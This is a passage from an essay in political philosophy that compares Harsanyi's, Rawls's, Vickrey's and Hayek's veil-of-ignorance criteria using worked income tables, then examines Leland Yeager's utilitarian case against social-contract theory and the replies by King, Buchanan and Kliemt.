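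Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, answer by distinguishing two kinds of lottery. In the 2009 version of the paper, they call the observer's imaginary chances of being each person "accidents of birth" and the real risks each person then faces "life chances". If the town gives Anna the scholarship, whether the observer gets it depends entirely on an accident of birth. If the town tosses a coin, Anna and Ben have equal life chances.

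For Harsanyi, the value of a policy is the sum of zⱼUⱼ, where zⱼ is the observer's chance of being person j and Uⱼ is the policy's expected utility for that person. Grant and colleagues show that an observer who treats the two kinds of lottery differently maximises the sum of zⱼφⱼ(Uⱼ), where the function φⱼ may be curved. If φⱼ is the square root for both residents, giving Anna the scholarship is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Tossing a coin gives each resident an expected utility of 0.5, which the observer values at the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, so the observer prefers the coin toss.

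The curves can also differ between people, which lets the observer take account of their different attitudes to risk. If we require her not to care which person faces a given risk, she can no longer do this, but she can still prefer fair procedures. If we require her to treat accidents of birth and life chances as interchangeable, she has to ignore fairness as well, and we are back to Harsanyi's average. His assumption that the observer applies expected utility to every lottery over lives therefore includes the moral judgement that it does not matter whether a person's bad luck comes from their birth or from a coin toss.

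In their 2011 paper, Grant and colleagues discuss an objection by the economist Marc Fleurbaey that applies to curved formulas too. Suppose the town could split the scholarship so that Anna and Ben each get something they consider exactly as good as an even chance of the whole. The coin toss leaves one of them with nothing and the split does not, yet the observer with the square roots values both at about 0.71. Fleurbaey's alternative is to work out the value of each possible result first, taking account of its inequality, and only then to average over the coin. With square roots again, the three formulas give:

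| | Harsanyi's average | Curve applied to each person's chances | Curve applied to each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Anna | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Split it | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Figures can be compared only within a column. An observer who uses Fleurbaey's formula prefers to split the scholarship, but she sees no advantage in tossing a coin over giving it to Anna. Grant and colleagues prove that, if a society has at least three members and their preferences are varied enough, only a utilitarian can satisfy the assumptions behind both curved formulas. A follower of Harsanyi can welcome this result, but it will not persuade someone who rejects one set of assumptions out of concern for fair chances, or the other out of concern about unequal results.

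### Agreement and the authority of the result

Neither theorem assumes an agreement. Observers can have the same extended preferences without ever having met, and a single observer still arrives at an average without the requirement that preferences be shared. Harsanyi's test therefore supports claim 1, that a person can state and defend an ignorance test without a contract, though the defence is only as good as the theorems' assumptions.

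The Pareto condition in the aggregation theorem comes closer to a contract, because it requires the social ranking to follow any preference that everybody shares. But Harsanyi uses it to judge cases where people disagree. With equal weights and the original units, the town builds the pool although Ben would prefer the library. Ben has no veto, and the result doesn't depend on whether he could accept it.

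A contract might still be useful where the proof doesn't give a single answer. If Mongin is right that impartial observers can have different extended preferences, a town with several such observers and money for only one building has to settle on one of their rankings. The observers could do this by agreement, but each would already have applied the ignorance test, so the test would not depend on the agreement.

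Ben could follow the proof and still ask why he should have to live without a library because of what an imaginary observer would choose. Greaves notes that people can reasonably doubt whether the overall good is the same as what a self-interested person would prefer if they didn't know who they were. Grant and colleagues report a similar complaint by the economist John Roemer, who thinks that relying on such an observer reduces justice to prudence. Harsanyi could answer that this is what he means by a moral judgement, but then Ben needs a reason to accept that definition, and the theorem doesn't provide one. If Ben accepts all four assumptions and the figures in the table, he must also accept that the pool is morally better, but the proof gives him no reason to accept the assumptions or to put the verdict ahead of his own interests.

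## How the four criteria rank the same societies

Harsanyi's assumptions matter in practice only if a chooser who rejects one of them would pick a different society. To see whether this happens, suppose a country has five equally large groups and must adopt one of three sets of rules. Liberties and opportunities are equal under all three, so only yearly incomes differ. In thousands of dollars, they are:

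| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 200 | 78.4 |
| B | 25 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 85 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 40 | 35 |

Suppose also that everyone has the same tastes, so that Vickrey's chooser and Harsanyi's observer reason alike. If they are indifferent to risk, they consider only the average and choose A.

Most people are more cautious than that. A chooser with logarithmic utility values every doubling of income equally, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 is worth as much to her as going from $40,000 to $80,000. For her, five equally likely incomes are as good as a guaranteed income equal to the fifth root of their product. Under A this is

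(2 × 40 × 60 × 90 × 200)^(1/5) ≈ 38.7,

compared with 45.8 under B and 34.8 under C, so she chooses B.

Rawls's parties would choose C. Since liberties and opportunities are equal, only the difference principle applies. If income stands in for the other primary goods, the parties look for the rules under which the lowest income is highest, and under C it is $30,000.

Someone who maximises expected utility can also choose C, but only if they are extraordinarily cautious. If an income of x has a utility of −1/x⁵, the guaranteed equivalents are 2.8 for A, 33.0 for B and 33.9 for C. This chooser would rather have $3,000 a year for certain than live under A, which offers four chances in five of $40,000 or more. Arrow argued that Rawls's position does not differ sharply from a modest utilitarianism that relies only on how people rank outcomes. The example partly supports him, because a utilitarian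 could endorse C, but only by assuming a degree of caution that hardly anyone shows.

Hayek's person-at-random criterion gives no ranking here. For any two sets of rules, one is better for the lowest group and worse for the other four. A child placed at random has a four-in-five chance of receiving at least $40,000 under A and only a one-in-five chance under C, but C guarantees at least $30,000 and A does not. To choose between them, we would have to weigh A's larger gains against its risk of poverty, and Hayek denied that legislators have the figures for this. He would probably also have refused to apply his criterion to a list of incomes.

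### When every position improves

If every income under C rises by $5,000, to $35,000, $37,000, $40,000, $43,000 and $45,000, all four criteria favour the change. Vickrey's chooser and Harsanyi's observer do better in every position they might occupy, whatever their attitude to risk. Rawls's criterion favours the change because the lowest income rises. Hayek's legislator can tell without figures that a child placed at random has better prospects.

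The criteria no longer agree when we compare the improved C with B. The two lowest groups do better under the improved C and the other three do worse. The chooser with logarithmic utility still prefers B, since the improved C is worth only 39.8 to her. Rawls's parties still prefer C, and Hayek's legislator still cannot say which is better.

If tastes differ, Harsanyi's criterion can reject a change that raises income at every rank. Suppose the pilot from the earlier example has $70,000 and the walker has $30,000. A new law gives the walker $71,000 and the pilot $31,000. The higher and the lower income have both risen, so the other three criteria favour the new law. But Harsanyi's observer would reject it because average utility falls from 7.5 to about 5.5, as the larger income now goes to someone who gets little from it. Average utility cannot fall when each person's own income rises, as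 it does in the improved C.

### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, called maximin an "unusual rule" and denied that it suits choices under uncertainty in general. He thought it plausible when a choice has three features:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- She cares little about getting more than the minimum she can be sure of.
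- The alternatives have outcomes she could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position has all of these features to a high degree. The parties cannot even list the kinds of society they might live in, let alone say how likely each one is. His two principles guarantee everyone's liberties and a satisfactory minimum, and the parties do not want to risk these for more money. Utilitarianism, by contrast, might permit serfdom. Rawls said that a person would choose his principles if an enemy were going to assign them their place in society, but that the parties should not assume such an enemy exists, because they should not reason from false premises.

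In the example, these considerations favour C over A but hardly favour C over B. A's lowest income, $2,000, is hard to accept. B's lowest income is $25,000, only $5,000 less than C's, and the other four groups all do better under B, with incomes of up to $85,000. Most people would care about gains of that size. There is also no danger of serfdom, because liberties are equal under all three sets of rules.

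Rawls (1974) later tried, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, to make his case independent of the decision rule. He wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and he defended only the standard. One of his reasons was that richer groups could accept a loss more easily than the poorest group could. If the country moves from C to B, the poorest group loses so that richer groups can gain. If it moves from B to C, the richer groups lose, but Rawls argued that they remain more fortunate and, if they care about how they compare with others, give up that much less.

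This is a good reason to give $5,000 for the poorest group more weight than $5,000 for any other group. It does not seem strong enough to justify C, where the other groups lose $3,000, $10,000, $22,000 and $45,000 so that the poorest can gain $5,000. One of those groups started with only $35,000.

Rawls had noticed a more extreme form of this problem in his book. Suppose one option pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, the first pays 0 or 1,000 and the second pays 0.001 or 1. Maximin always favours the second option, and Rawls agreed that this becomes irrational once n is large enough. The difference principle also seems to make the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the rich depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. Part of his answer was that he did not intend the principle for such abstract possibilities. But B and C are much less far-fetched, so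 this answer doesn't help with them.

### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi's 1975 article against maximin includes the case of a New Yorker offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, which he would have to fly to. Since the plane might crash, maximin requires him to take the bad job. Rawls can answer that he never recommended the rule for a choice like this, because the New Yorker knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about having a better job than the one he can be sure of.

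Harsanyi also objected that people who follow maximin act as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst position. In the worked example, a chooser who is indifferent to risk and thinks the four higher positions equally likely will prefer C to B only if she believes she has more than an 80 per cent chance of being in the lowest group. With logarithmic utility the figure is about 68 per cent, still far above the actual chance of one in five. A follower of Rawls will reply that the parties have no such belief, because they do not assign probabilities at all. That is a fair account of their reasoning, but it does not explain why people who assign no probabilities should choose as a pessimist would.

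Harsanyi also tested the difference principle as a moral standard with the case of a doctor who has only enough of an antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months at most. The cancer patient is worse off, so a principle that gives priority to the worst off seems to require the doctor to treat him. Rawls answered that his principle applies to a society's main institutions and not to a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi replied that the size of the case makes no difference, since a society must also decide whether to spend its medical resources where they do the most good or on the sickest patients.

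That reply seems right, although Rawls could add that he compares the lifelong prospects of social groups, and people with cancer are not a social class. The example then doesn't count against the difference principle, but the principle can't be used to answer the question about medicine.

### A position between the average and the minimum

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepted Harsanyi's equal chances and his comparisons of utility but rejected his decision rule. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement. Under B, for example, everyone gets at least 25, with a 0.8 chance of at least 10 more, a 0.6 chance of another 10, a 0.4 chance of another 15 and a 0.2 chance of another 25. Multiplying each improvement by its chance and adding the results to 25 gives the ordinary average of 50.

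Buchak thinks that a rational person may give these improvements less weight than their chances suggest. A person who squares each chance values B at

25 + (0.64 × 10) + (0.36 × 10) + (0.16 × 15) + (0.04 × 25) = 38.4.

A more cautious person might cube the chances or raise them to the fourth power. With income as the measure of utility, the three sets of rules then score:

| Weight given to a chance p | A | B | C |
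|---|---|---|---|
| p | 78.4 | 50 | 35 |
| p² | 42.7 | 38.4 | 32.9 |
| p³ | 28.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| p⁴ | 21.1 | 30.8 | 31.3 |

The two extremes are expected utility, in the top row, and maximin, which gives an improvement no weight unless it is certain.

Buchak allows people a wide range of attitudes to risk in their own lives, so she needs a way to decide which attitude to use behind the veil. She asks how we choose for someone else. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would relieve a pulled muscle a little. You might gamble on heat for your own shoulder, but you should give him ice unless you know he would take the risk. Buchak concludes that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should assume the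 most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The parties behind her veil all adopt this attitude, so they give more weight to people who are relatively badly off, but some weight to everyone.

This fits the results of a health care study by Nord, which Buchak cites. His subjects gave the interests of the worst-off patients about five times as much weight as those of the best off, but most were not nearly so cautious about their own health. On Buchak's account, they may take risks with their own lives that they should not take with other people's.

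The proposal does not settle the choice between A, B and C until we know how much caution is reasonable, and Buchak admits that she cannot draw a precise line. We can get some idea by asking what guaranteed income a person would value as much as an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. It is $25,000 for someone who squares the chances, $12,500 for someone who cubes them and $6,250 for someone who uses the fourth power. If $6,250 seems unreasonably low, C ranks below B.

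Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, raised a more serious problem. He argued that when the policies themselves are risky, Buchak's approach can recommend choices that everyone rejects. Suppose one policy gives Ben 12 for certain and gives Anna either 12 or nothing on a coin toss, while another gives Anna 4 and Ben 13 for certain. If Anna squares her chances, the coin toss is worth only 0.25 × 12 = 3 to her, so she and Ben both prefer the second policy. A chooser who is equally likely to be either of them might treat the coin and her identity as a single lottery. The first policy then gives her a three-in-four chance of 12, which is worth 0.5625 × 12 = 6.75 if she also squares her chances. The second is worth 4 + (0.25 × 9) = 6.25, so she picks the first policy even though Anna and Ben both prefer the second.

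Buchak's article considers only policies whose results are certain, and she could refuse to combine the two kinds of chance. But nearly all real policies have uncertain results, so she would still need another way to evaluate those policies.

### Whether the parties can know the size of each class

A chooser who gives weight to every position has to know how many people will occupy each one. Suppose that only 2 per cent of people under A had $2,000 and that the other four groups divided the rest of the population equally. The guaranteed equivalent of A for the chooser with logarithmic utility would rise from $38,700 to about $75,000, and she would prefer A to B. Someone who follows maximin would still choose C.

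Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argued that Rawls's parties could not get this information, even if they knew a great deal about their society's economy. The number of people in each class depends partly on the wages needed to attract enough firefighters, doctors and teachers. Those wages depend on how each person weighs leisure against pay, and even on how much they envy their neighbours. Labour markets are also hard to predict, and some people have more power in them than others.

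In a later article (2023), Buchak asked what would follow if the parties could know the size of each class. She thought they should be free to use this information, because it would not let anyone favour themselves. If you learn that 60 per cent of people will be upper class, you still don't know whether you will be one of them.

Weithman agrees about the bias but thinks the parties have to avoid more than bias. The size of a society's classes may result from injustice. Suppose there are few doctors because the existing ones keep others out of medical school. If the parties use the resulting class sizes to choose their principles, they treat the restriction as a fixed fact, and the principles they choose are poor grounds for condemning it. Weithman also wants the most basic principles of justice to apply to people as free and equal persons, whatever society they live in. He allows that Buchak's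 method may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

His argument is a good reason not to derive first principles from one country's statistics. It is a weaker objection to Buchak's principle, because her parties could adopt a general formula for ranking distributions and let later governments fill in the class sizes. To choose the formula, they would need to know how cautious to be on behalf of strangers, but not how many people each class will contain.

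### The economies each principle would produce

The worked example takes incomes as given. In *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, Chung (2022) pointed out that parties who understand economics would ask how each principle affects what people earn. His model has two groups, entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. For each unit of working time, a worker earns 1 and an entrepreneur earns β, which is greater than 1. The government taxes entrepreneurs at rate t and gives the money to the workers. A person's well-being is the square root of their income after tax and transfers, plus their free time. Everyone chooses the working time that maximizes their own well-being, so entrepreneurs work less when the tax is higher.

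A utilitarian government maximises total well-being with a tax of (β − 1)/(2β). Chung assumes that the difference principle looks only at income, and he assigns to Rawls the highest tax that meets this requirement, (β − 1)/β, which is twice as high. If β is 4, the two taxes are 37.5 and 75 per cent. With T for the total time each person has, the formulas give:

| | Entrepreneurs | Workers |
|---|---|---|
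| Utilitarian tax | T + 0.63 | T + 1.19 |
| Rawlsian tax | T + 0.25 | T + 1 |

Both groups are better off under utilitarianism, and Chung finds the same whenever β is above 3. The parties could then choose utilitarianism without settling the dispute over probabilities and caution. As a rough guide to β, he notes that the average income of the richest fifth of Americans was 9.4 times that of the poorest fifth between 2010 and 2017.

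But the result depends on negative working hours. Chung's formula for the time a worker spends working is (1 − β²t(1 − t))/4. When β is 4, this gives about −0.69 under the utilitarian tax and −0.5 under the Rawlsian one, although the model requires working time to be at least zero. If we impose that limit, the workers stop working and live on the transfer, which is largest at a tax of 50 per cent. The difference principle then requires that tax, while total well-being is greatest at about 28 per cent. The workers get T + 1 at 50 per cent and about T + 0.89 at 28 per cent, so utilitarianism no longer makes both groups better off.

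Chung uses income to pick the Rawlsian tax but compares it with the utilitarian tax by well-being, which includes free time. His result could not hold if both principles used the same measure of advantage. Rules that make every group better off also improve the lowest position, so maximising the lowest position would not lead to the worse rules. Chung considers the reply that a follower of Rawls would adopt the utilitarian tax if it were better for the workers. He rejects it because a society that publicly sets its taxes to maximise total well-being is utilitarian. But a society could openly set the same tax for the workers' sake.

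Chung is still right that the parties should ask which incomes are possible. If entrepreneurs would stop working under the taxes C requires, the country may not be able to achieve C.

### Where the four differ

Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, say that Harsanyi and Rawls reach different conclusions because they treat uncertainty differently, not because they view the original position differently. In the worked example this is nearly true, because everyone has the same tastes and only incomes vary. In general, the four versions differ in more ways:

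| | Vickrey | Harsanyi | Hayek | Rawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the chooser does not know | Their income | Their own position and that of people they love; from 1955, also their tastes | Their children's position | Their position, talents, aims, attitude to risk, generation and kind of society |
| Probabilities | Equal | Equal | A random draw, but without usable figures | None |
| Decision rule | Highest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Best chances for a person picked at random | Close to maximin, because of the special features of the choice |
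| What counts | Income, valued by the chooser's own tastes | Each person's own utility | Opportunities | Primary goods |
| Object of the judgement | Distributions of income | Whole societies, including their rules | Lasting general rules | The basic structure |

Most of these differences do not depend on a contract. One person choosing alone could know as little as Rawls's parties do, refuse to guess probabilities and compare lives by primary goods. Rawls used the veil partly to rule out threats, which matter only in bargaining, but a lone chooser also needs the veil to avoid favouring themselves. Hayek judged general rules instead of incomes without supposing that anyone had agreed to the rules.

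The decision rule depends partly on a contract. A person choosing alone may be cautious because they have no probabilities or because they care little about gains above a decent minimum. They may also be cautious on behalf of strangers, as Buchak recommends, and so favour the worse off without promising anything. An agreement adds the strains of commitment. These give the parties a further reason to reject A, because few people could honestly promise to uphold rules that might leave them with $2,000 a year. They give much less reason to prefer C to B, since someone who could keep such a promise on $30,000 could probably keep it on $25,000.

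## Yeager's case against a contract, and the replies

Yeager would have thought this promise unnecessary. Hardly anyone could bear to live on $2,000 a year, and that is a good reason to reject rules that might leave people with so little, with or without a promise to uphold them. His case against contract theory applies the same reasoning to every rule that people might agree on.

### From ignorance to happiness

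The argument has three steps, though Yeager does not number them:

1. People who set aside their own interests still need some ground for preferring one set of rules to another.
2. The only plausible ground is that the preferred rules do more for people's happiness.
3. Anyone can study the effects of rules on happiness directly, so an imagined agreement adds only a fiction.

Suppose a village has to decide whether well owners may charge whatever they like in a drought. Villagers who don't know whether they own a well can't settle this by asking what they would agree to, because that is what they are trying to find out. They have to consider who would go thirsty under each rule, and whether anyone would still dig new wells. Somebody who has never heard of the veil of ignorance can reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

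Yeager says that agreement cannot itself be the criterion of what to agree on. He borrows an example from the economist John Broome, in which a woman called Jane gives up an independent life to look after her elderly mother. Jane chose freely, but it doesn't follow that the choice was good for her, or even that it maximized their combined happiness. That doesn't mean anyone should have stopped her. Similarly, a policy can be bad even if everyone voted for it.

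The first step seems right. Contract theorists also have to say what the parties care about, as Rawls did when he listed the primary goods. The other two steps are more doubtful.

### Whether happiness is the only ground

Yeager expected a contract theorist to answer that people behind the veil would choose rules because they are fair. He then asked why fairness is desirable. One answer is that it just is, which ends the discussion, and Yeager plainly thought this was a refusal to argue. The other is that people who treat one another fairly are better able to pursue happiness.

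But Yeager gave the same kind of answer about happiness. In *Reply to Professors Machan and Kliemt* (1987), he wrote that nobody can prove general happiness preferable to general misery, because no further argument is possible for an ultimate value. If happiness can be ultimate, he needs a reason why fairness can't be ultimate too. If a clinic sees its patients in alphabetical order, the average wait is the same as if it saw them in order of arrival, but Mr Young has a reasonable complaint. A utilitarian can reply that the rule makes Mr Young resentful and therefore less happy. That is probably true, but he resents the rule because he thinks it unfair.

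Yeager also had a test for people who say they care about rights for their own sake. He asked them to suppose that strict respect for rights led to general misery. If they would then give up the rights, he concluded, they had valued rights for their good consequences. He repeated the test in 2001, and the philosopher David Gordon objected in *In Defense of Misesian Ethics* (The Mises Review, 2001) that the conclusion does not follow. Gordon would do a great deal to avoid losing all his money, but that does not make getting rich his supreme goal. Someone can likewise abandon a fair rule to prevent a famine and still think that fairness matters apart from happiness.

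Yeager also found hidden utilitarianism in Rawls, because the parties want goods that help people carry out their plans, and because Rawls discussed whether his principles would make people envious. But a philosopher can discuss the effects of rules without judging the rules by the happiness they produce. Long (2003), in his review essay *Ethics as Social Science*, makes this reply on behalf of Kant, whom Yeager had also called a secret utilitarian. Kant thought that a lie only works where most people tell the truth, so a liar cannot consistently will that everyone lie. His argument depends on what would happen if everybody lied, but it would be just as good if the result were pleasant.

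Another problem is that Yeager's utilitarianism covers so much. In *Are Teleological Rights Theories Utilitarian?*, Machan (1987) complained that Yeager called every theory utilitarian if it held that morality serves some good end. Machan defended individual rights because people need them to pursue happiness, but he required that the happiness come from their own choices. He would object to a wise official arranging a man's career, even if this made the man happier than he could have made himself. Yeager answered that he and Machan disagreed only about a label, if at all. But if "utilitarian" covers Machan, it may cover Rawls too, and the second step becomes easy to accept because it excludes so little. A contract theorist could accept it and still reject average utilitarianism.

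### What a promise adds

Yeager supported the third step with an argument by the philosopher Brand Blanshard about why people should obey the law. Suppose someone tells me that I must obey because I am a party to a social contract. If I had no duty to keep contracts before I made this one, it does not bind me, and neither do any later contracts that depend on it. If I did have such a duty, then some duties do not come from the social contract, and we can use them instead of the contract to explain why I should obey.

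Blanshard was right that a contract cannot create the duty to keep contracts. That does not by itself make a contract superfluous, because the general duty does not determine what someone owes or to whom. A tenant had a duty to keep her contracts long before she signed a lease, but she owes this landlord $900 a month only because she signed.

Yeager himself quoted a passage from Rawls that helps to explain this. Rawls wrote in 1955 that the point of promising is to give up one's freedom to act on the merits of each case, so that other people can make plans. The tenant may have signed because the flat would make her happy, but if a nicer one becomes available the next day, she can't leave without notice merely because moving would now make her happier. People's reasons for making a promise therefore differ from the reason the promise gives them to keep it. Even if everyone agreed to a constitution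 only for the sake of happiness, their agreement would add a new reason to keep to it.

All this is true of promises that people have actually made. An imagined promise adds no such reason, and Dworkin's example of the poker players is enough to show that without Blanshard's dilemma. Blanshard was also asking why people should obey the law, which the ignorance test is not meant to explain. A shopkeeper may think that a tax fails the test and still believe that she ought to pay it. Yeager allowed for this when he said that he might have a moral duty to obey an absolute monarch whose form of government he rejected.

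Yeager explained political obligation without appealing to any agreement. Most of us put up with a neighbour's lawnmower because we want the neighbour to put up with ours, and because we like to think of ourselves as considerate. He thought that people obey a reasonably decent government for much the same reasons. He insisted that welcoming an arrangement is different from consenting to it. He was glad to have seat belts in his car and would probably have bought them anyway, but the law required the manufacturer to install them and gave him no choice.

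Yeager's sharpest remarks were about the word "conceptual", which some contract theorists put before "agreement". He thought they added it to protect their statements from the objection that they were untrue. In *Contract, Utility, and the Evaluation of Institutions*, the philosopher King (1988) replied that the word only marks a claim about what people would accept under stated conditions. He added that nobody can think about human action without asking what would happen if circumstances were different.

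King's reply is fair, and Yeager can hardly object to imaginary situations in general, since he approved of Hayek's lottery for children, which no country has ever held. He accepted a fiction as an aid to thought, provided that we can restate the argument without it. Harsanyi's test passes, because we can restate its result as "choose the rules with the highest average utility". But we can also restate Rawls's concern about good faith as "choose rules that people could willingly uphold in every position". Neither restatement mentions a contract, and they differ in meaning, so removing the fiction from a contract theory does not always leave utilitarianism.

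### Consent as the standard

Yeager's main target was the economist James Buchanan, who won the Nobel memorial prize in 1986, rather than Rawls. Buchanan held that consent is itself the standard for judging rules, not a way of discovering which rules meet some other standard. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he wrote that what is good is whatever "tends to emerge" from the free choices of those involved. In his view, an outsider cannot say in advance what is good.

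Buchanan compared politics to a market, where people who want different things look for a deal that benefits them all. He contrasted this with a jury, whose members all try to answer the same question correctly. He thought people who treat politics like a jury's work will want to impose the truth once they believe they have found it. Rawls's parties look more like jurors, since they have nothing to trade.

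Yeager replied with a story about three baseball umpires. One says he calls balls and strikes as they are, another says a pitch is neither until he calls it, and the third says he calls them as he sees them. Yeager sided with the third, who believes there is a right answer and knows he may get it wrong. Someone with this attitude can argue for a policy for years without wanting to force it on anybody. That answers Buchanan's worry about intolerance, but it doesn't show that political questions have right answers in the way that pitches do.

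Yeager also asked how anyone could judge a procedure only by the procedure that established it. A parliament might get its voting rules from a convention, which got its own rules from an earlier assembly, and at some point we would need a reason to think that one of these procedures was good. King argues that Buchanan had another standard, the principle that a government is legitimate only if the people it governs consent. Without such a standard, Yeager's objection would be a serious problem for Buchanan. Buchanan took this principle as a basic value, much as Yeager took happiness.

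King also rejects the charge that Buchanan made agreement the criterion of what to agree on. People who negotiate a constitution want safety, income, freedom of worship or whatever else they value, and they judge each proposal by those aims. Because they all accepted the result, they call it just. Outsiders see only that they agreed, and may wrongly suppose that agreement was their only reason.

Buchanan relied on real uncertainty, rather than an imaginary veil, to make these negotiations reasonably fair. People cannot foresee how lasting rules will affect them, and he called this a veil of uncertainty. A member of parliament in today's majority may want to let majorities seize property. But if the rule is likely to last fifty years, she has to consider that her party may spend thirty of them in opposition.

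This real uncertainty makes people less partial, but it does not give them equal chances. Suppose a permanent tax would cost each family in the richer half of a country 8 units of utility and benefit each family in the poorer half by 10. A family with an even chance of being in either half expects to gain

(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 8) = 1

and votes for the tax. A rich family that has a 70 per cent chance of staying in the richer half expects

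(0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 8) = −2.6

and votes against it. If the constitution requires unanimity, one such family can block the tax. Looking further ahead helps, since the family knows less about its great-grandchildren than about its children, but most people care less about their great-grandchildren too.

Buchanan seems to have recognized the difficulty. According to King, he said in his Nobel lecture that people might agree to some redistribution behind a "sufficiently thick veil of uncertainty, ignorance, or both". King thought Buchanan should leave out the ignorance. We cannot help being uncertain about the future, but somebody has to decide which facts a veil of ignorance will hide. If we hide people's wealth because it would be unjust for the rich to use it in bargaining, we have assumed something about justice before the bargaining begins, so the agreement cannot be what determines which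 rules are just.

This is a strong objection to Buchanan, who wanted to derive justice from the agreement. It is weaker against Rawls, because he meant the veil to express convictions people already hold, such as that being born rich is no reason to have better terms.

King's alternative has a serious drawback, because real people have to start from the positions they are in. On his account of Buchanan, a slave may judge slavery illegitimate, since he would never have agreed to it. But a proposal to end it is worth making only if it can win voluntary consent, and the slaveholders may want to be paid. The ignorance test can at least condemn slavery without the slaveholders' consent. King accepts starting from existing positions because he thinks the only alternative is force. He also thinks that Americans greatly exaggerate the injustices of their present arrangements. He may be right that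 a violent revolution would be worse in many countries, but while that justifies caution in changing unjust arrangements, it doesn't justify giving a veto to the people who profit from them.

### Judging from outside and taking part

King's main conclusion is that Yeager and Buchanan are much closer than Yeager's attack suggests. Both compare institutions that could really exist and want them to serve each person's own aims. Yeager judges as an observer, who studies what people say and do to work out what will make them happy, while Buchanan judges as a participant, who lets others decide what they want and finds out by bargaining with them. King claims that if both had the same information about people's goals, they would reach the same conclusions. He reports that Yeager suggested in an April 1988 lecture that the two views are the same, but King thought this went too far because observers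 and participants may learn different things.

One of King's own examples makes his claim doubtful. Three people can have 3, 4 and 5 under one arrangement, or 25, −2 and −3 under another. He uses the figures to show that anyone who judges by the total will sacrifice two people for the third, since the second arrangement has a total of 20 and the first 12. Judging by the average gives the same result, since the second arrangement averages 6.7 and the first 4.

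Suppose the figures are amounts of money and the three people can pay one another. The person with 25 could pay 7 to the second person and 9 to the third. The three would then have 9, 5 and 6, which is more than each has under the first arrangement, so Buchanan's participants could all accept the second arrangement with these payments. If payments are impossible, the second and third people will refuse, and the three will stay with 3, 4 and 5. An observer who adds up the amounts prefers the second arrangement whether or not payments are possible.

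Yeager might have sided with the participants, since he did not want to add up people's utilities. But he never said exactly how an observer should decide when people's happiness conflicts. An observer can give full weight to everyone's happiness and still decide against somebody, whereas a participant can refuse a proposal. King and Yeager are therefore right about cases where everyone can gain, but the two methods may lead to different results when someone has to lose.

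The person-at-random criterion would fill this gap. King says Yeager offered it in the 1988 lecture, drawing on Hayek and Harsanyi, but King rejected it in a footnote. If the criterion means maximising an average, it permits sacrificing the second and third people, because a person with an equal chance of being any of the three expects 6.7. If it means choosing as if we didn't know who we are, it imposes a veil of ignorance and assumes the justice it should establish.

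The complaint about averages applies to Harsanyi. It is less clear whether it applies to Hayek, who refused to calculate an average. The complaint about the veil is weaker against Yeager than against Buchanan, because Yeager never claimed that justice comes from an agreement. He can say that he values impartiality and uses the veil to apply it, but he would then have to explain why anyone else should value impartiality.

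### Why anyone should be impartial

The philosopher Hartmut Kliemt had already asked for that explanation in *On Leland Yeager's Utilitarianism* (1987). He accepted most of Yeager's objections to contract theory but thought that Yeager assumed an impartial point of view without arguing for it. His example was the regulation of new medicines. A utilitarian who asks whether the government should be able to keep a drug off the market considers the patients it might cure, the patients it might harm, the company's employees and perhaps even the laboratory animals. But counting all these interests does not show that everybody has a reason to accept the result, including the company's owner, who would lose a fortune.

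Kliemt thought a justification can appeal only to aims that people actually have. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in this way that every society needs some basic rules about property and violence, because people want to survive. The argument works for nearly everyone, but it would not persuade the members of a suicide club. Similarly, the company's owner may have no aim that the utilitarian argument serves.

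This criticism also applies to contract theory. If the owner has no interest in being impartial, he has no more reason to care what he would have agreed to behind a veil than to care about average utility. Kliemt did suggest a more practical use for impartial arguments. People might all do better in the long run if they expected one another to defend laws in public from an impartial point of view, and the idea of a contract might help to sustain that habit. He said this would depend on evidence about how such public beliefs work.

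Yeager replied that nobody can prove an ultimate value, and admitted that he might not have grasped Kliemt's points. He seems to have missed the main one. Kliemt was asking why the owner should care about everybody's happiness instead of his own, not why happiness is better than misery. Yeager did mention that someone might take one person's happiness as the standard, and jokingly suggested the economist Gordon Tullock's. He thought such alternatives so implausible that they strengthened the case for utilitarianism. But the owner can pursue his own happiness without proposing it as a standard for everyone.

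In *Ethics as Social Science* (2001), Yeager returned to contract theory as one of several rivals to utilitarianism, along with theories of rights and appeals to particular intuitions. According to Gordon's review in The Mises Review, the book rests its whole case on one value judgement, that happiness is better than misery, and treats peaceful cooperation as the main means to happiness. Gordon's chief objection, which is close to Kliemt's, is that we have to know whose happiness counts before we can apply this judgement, and that requires further value judgements that the first one does not supply.

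Long reports that the book's definition of utilitarianism leaves open whether people should promote everyone's happiness or their own, because Yeager thought people with either aim should act the same way in practice. If that were always true, the eldest child and the youngest would favour the same inheritance law without any ignorance test. Yeager may be right that nearly everyone gains in the long run from rules against theft. But many disputes are about how to divide a gain, and he still needs a reason for the eldest child to be impartial in those.

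### What each person could accept

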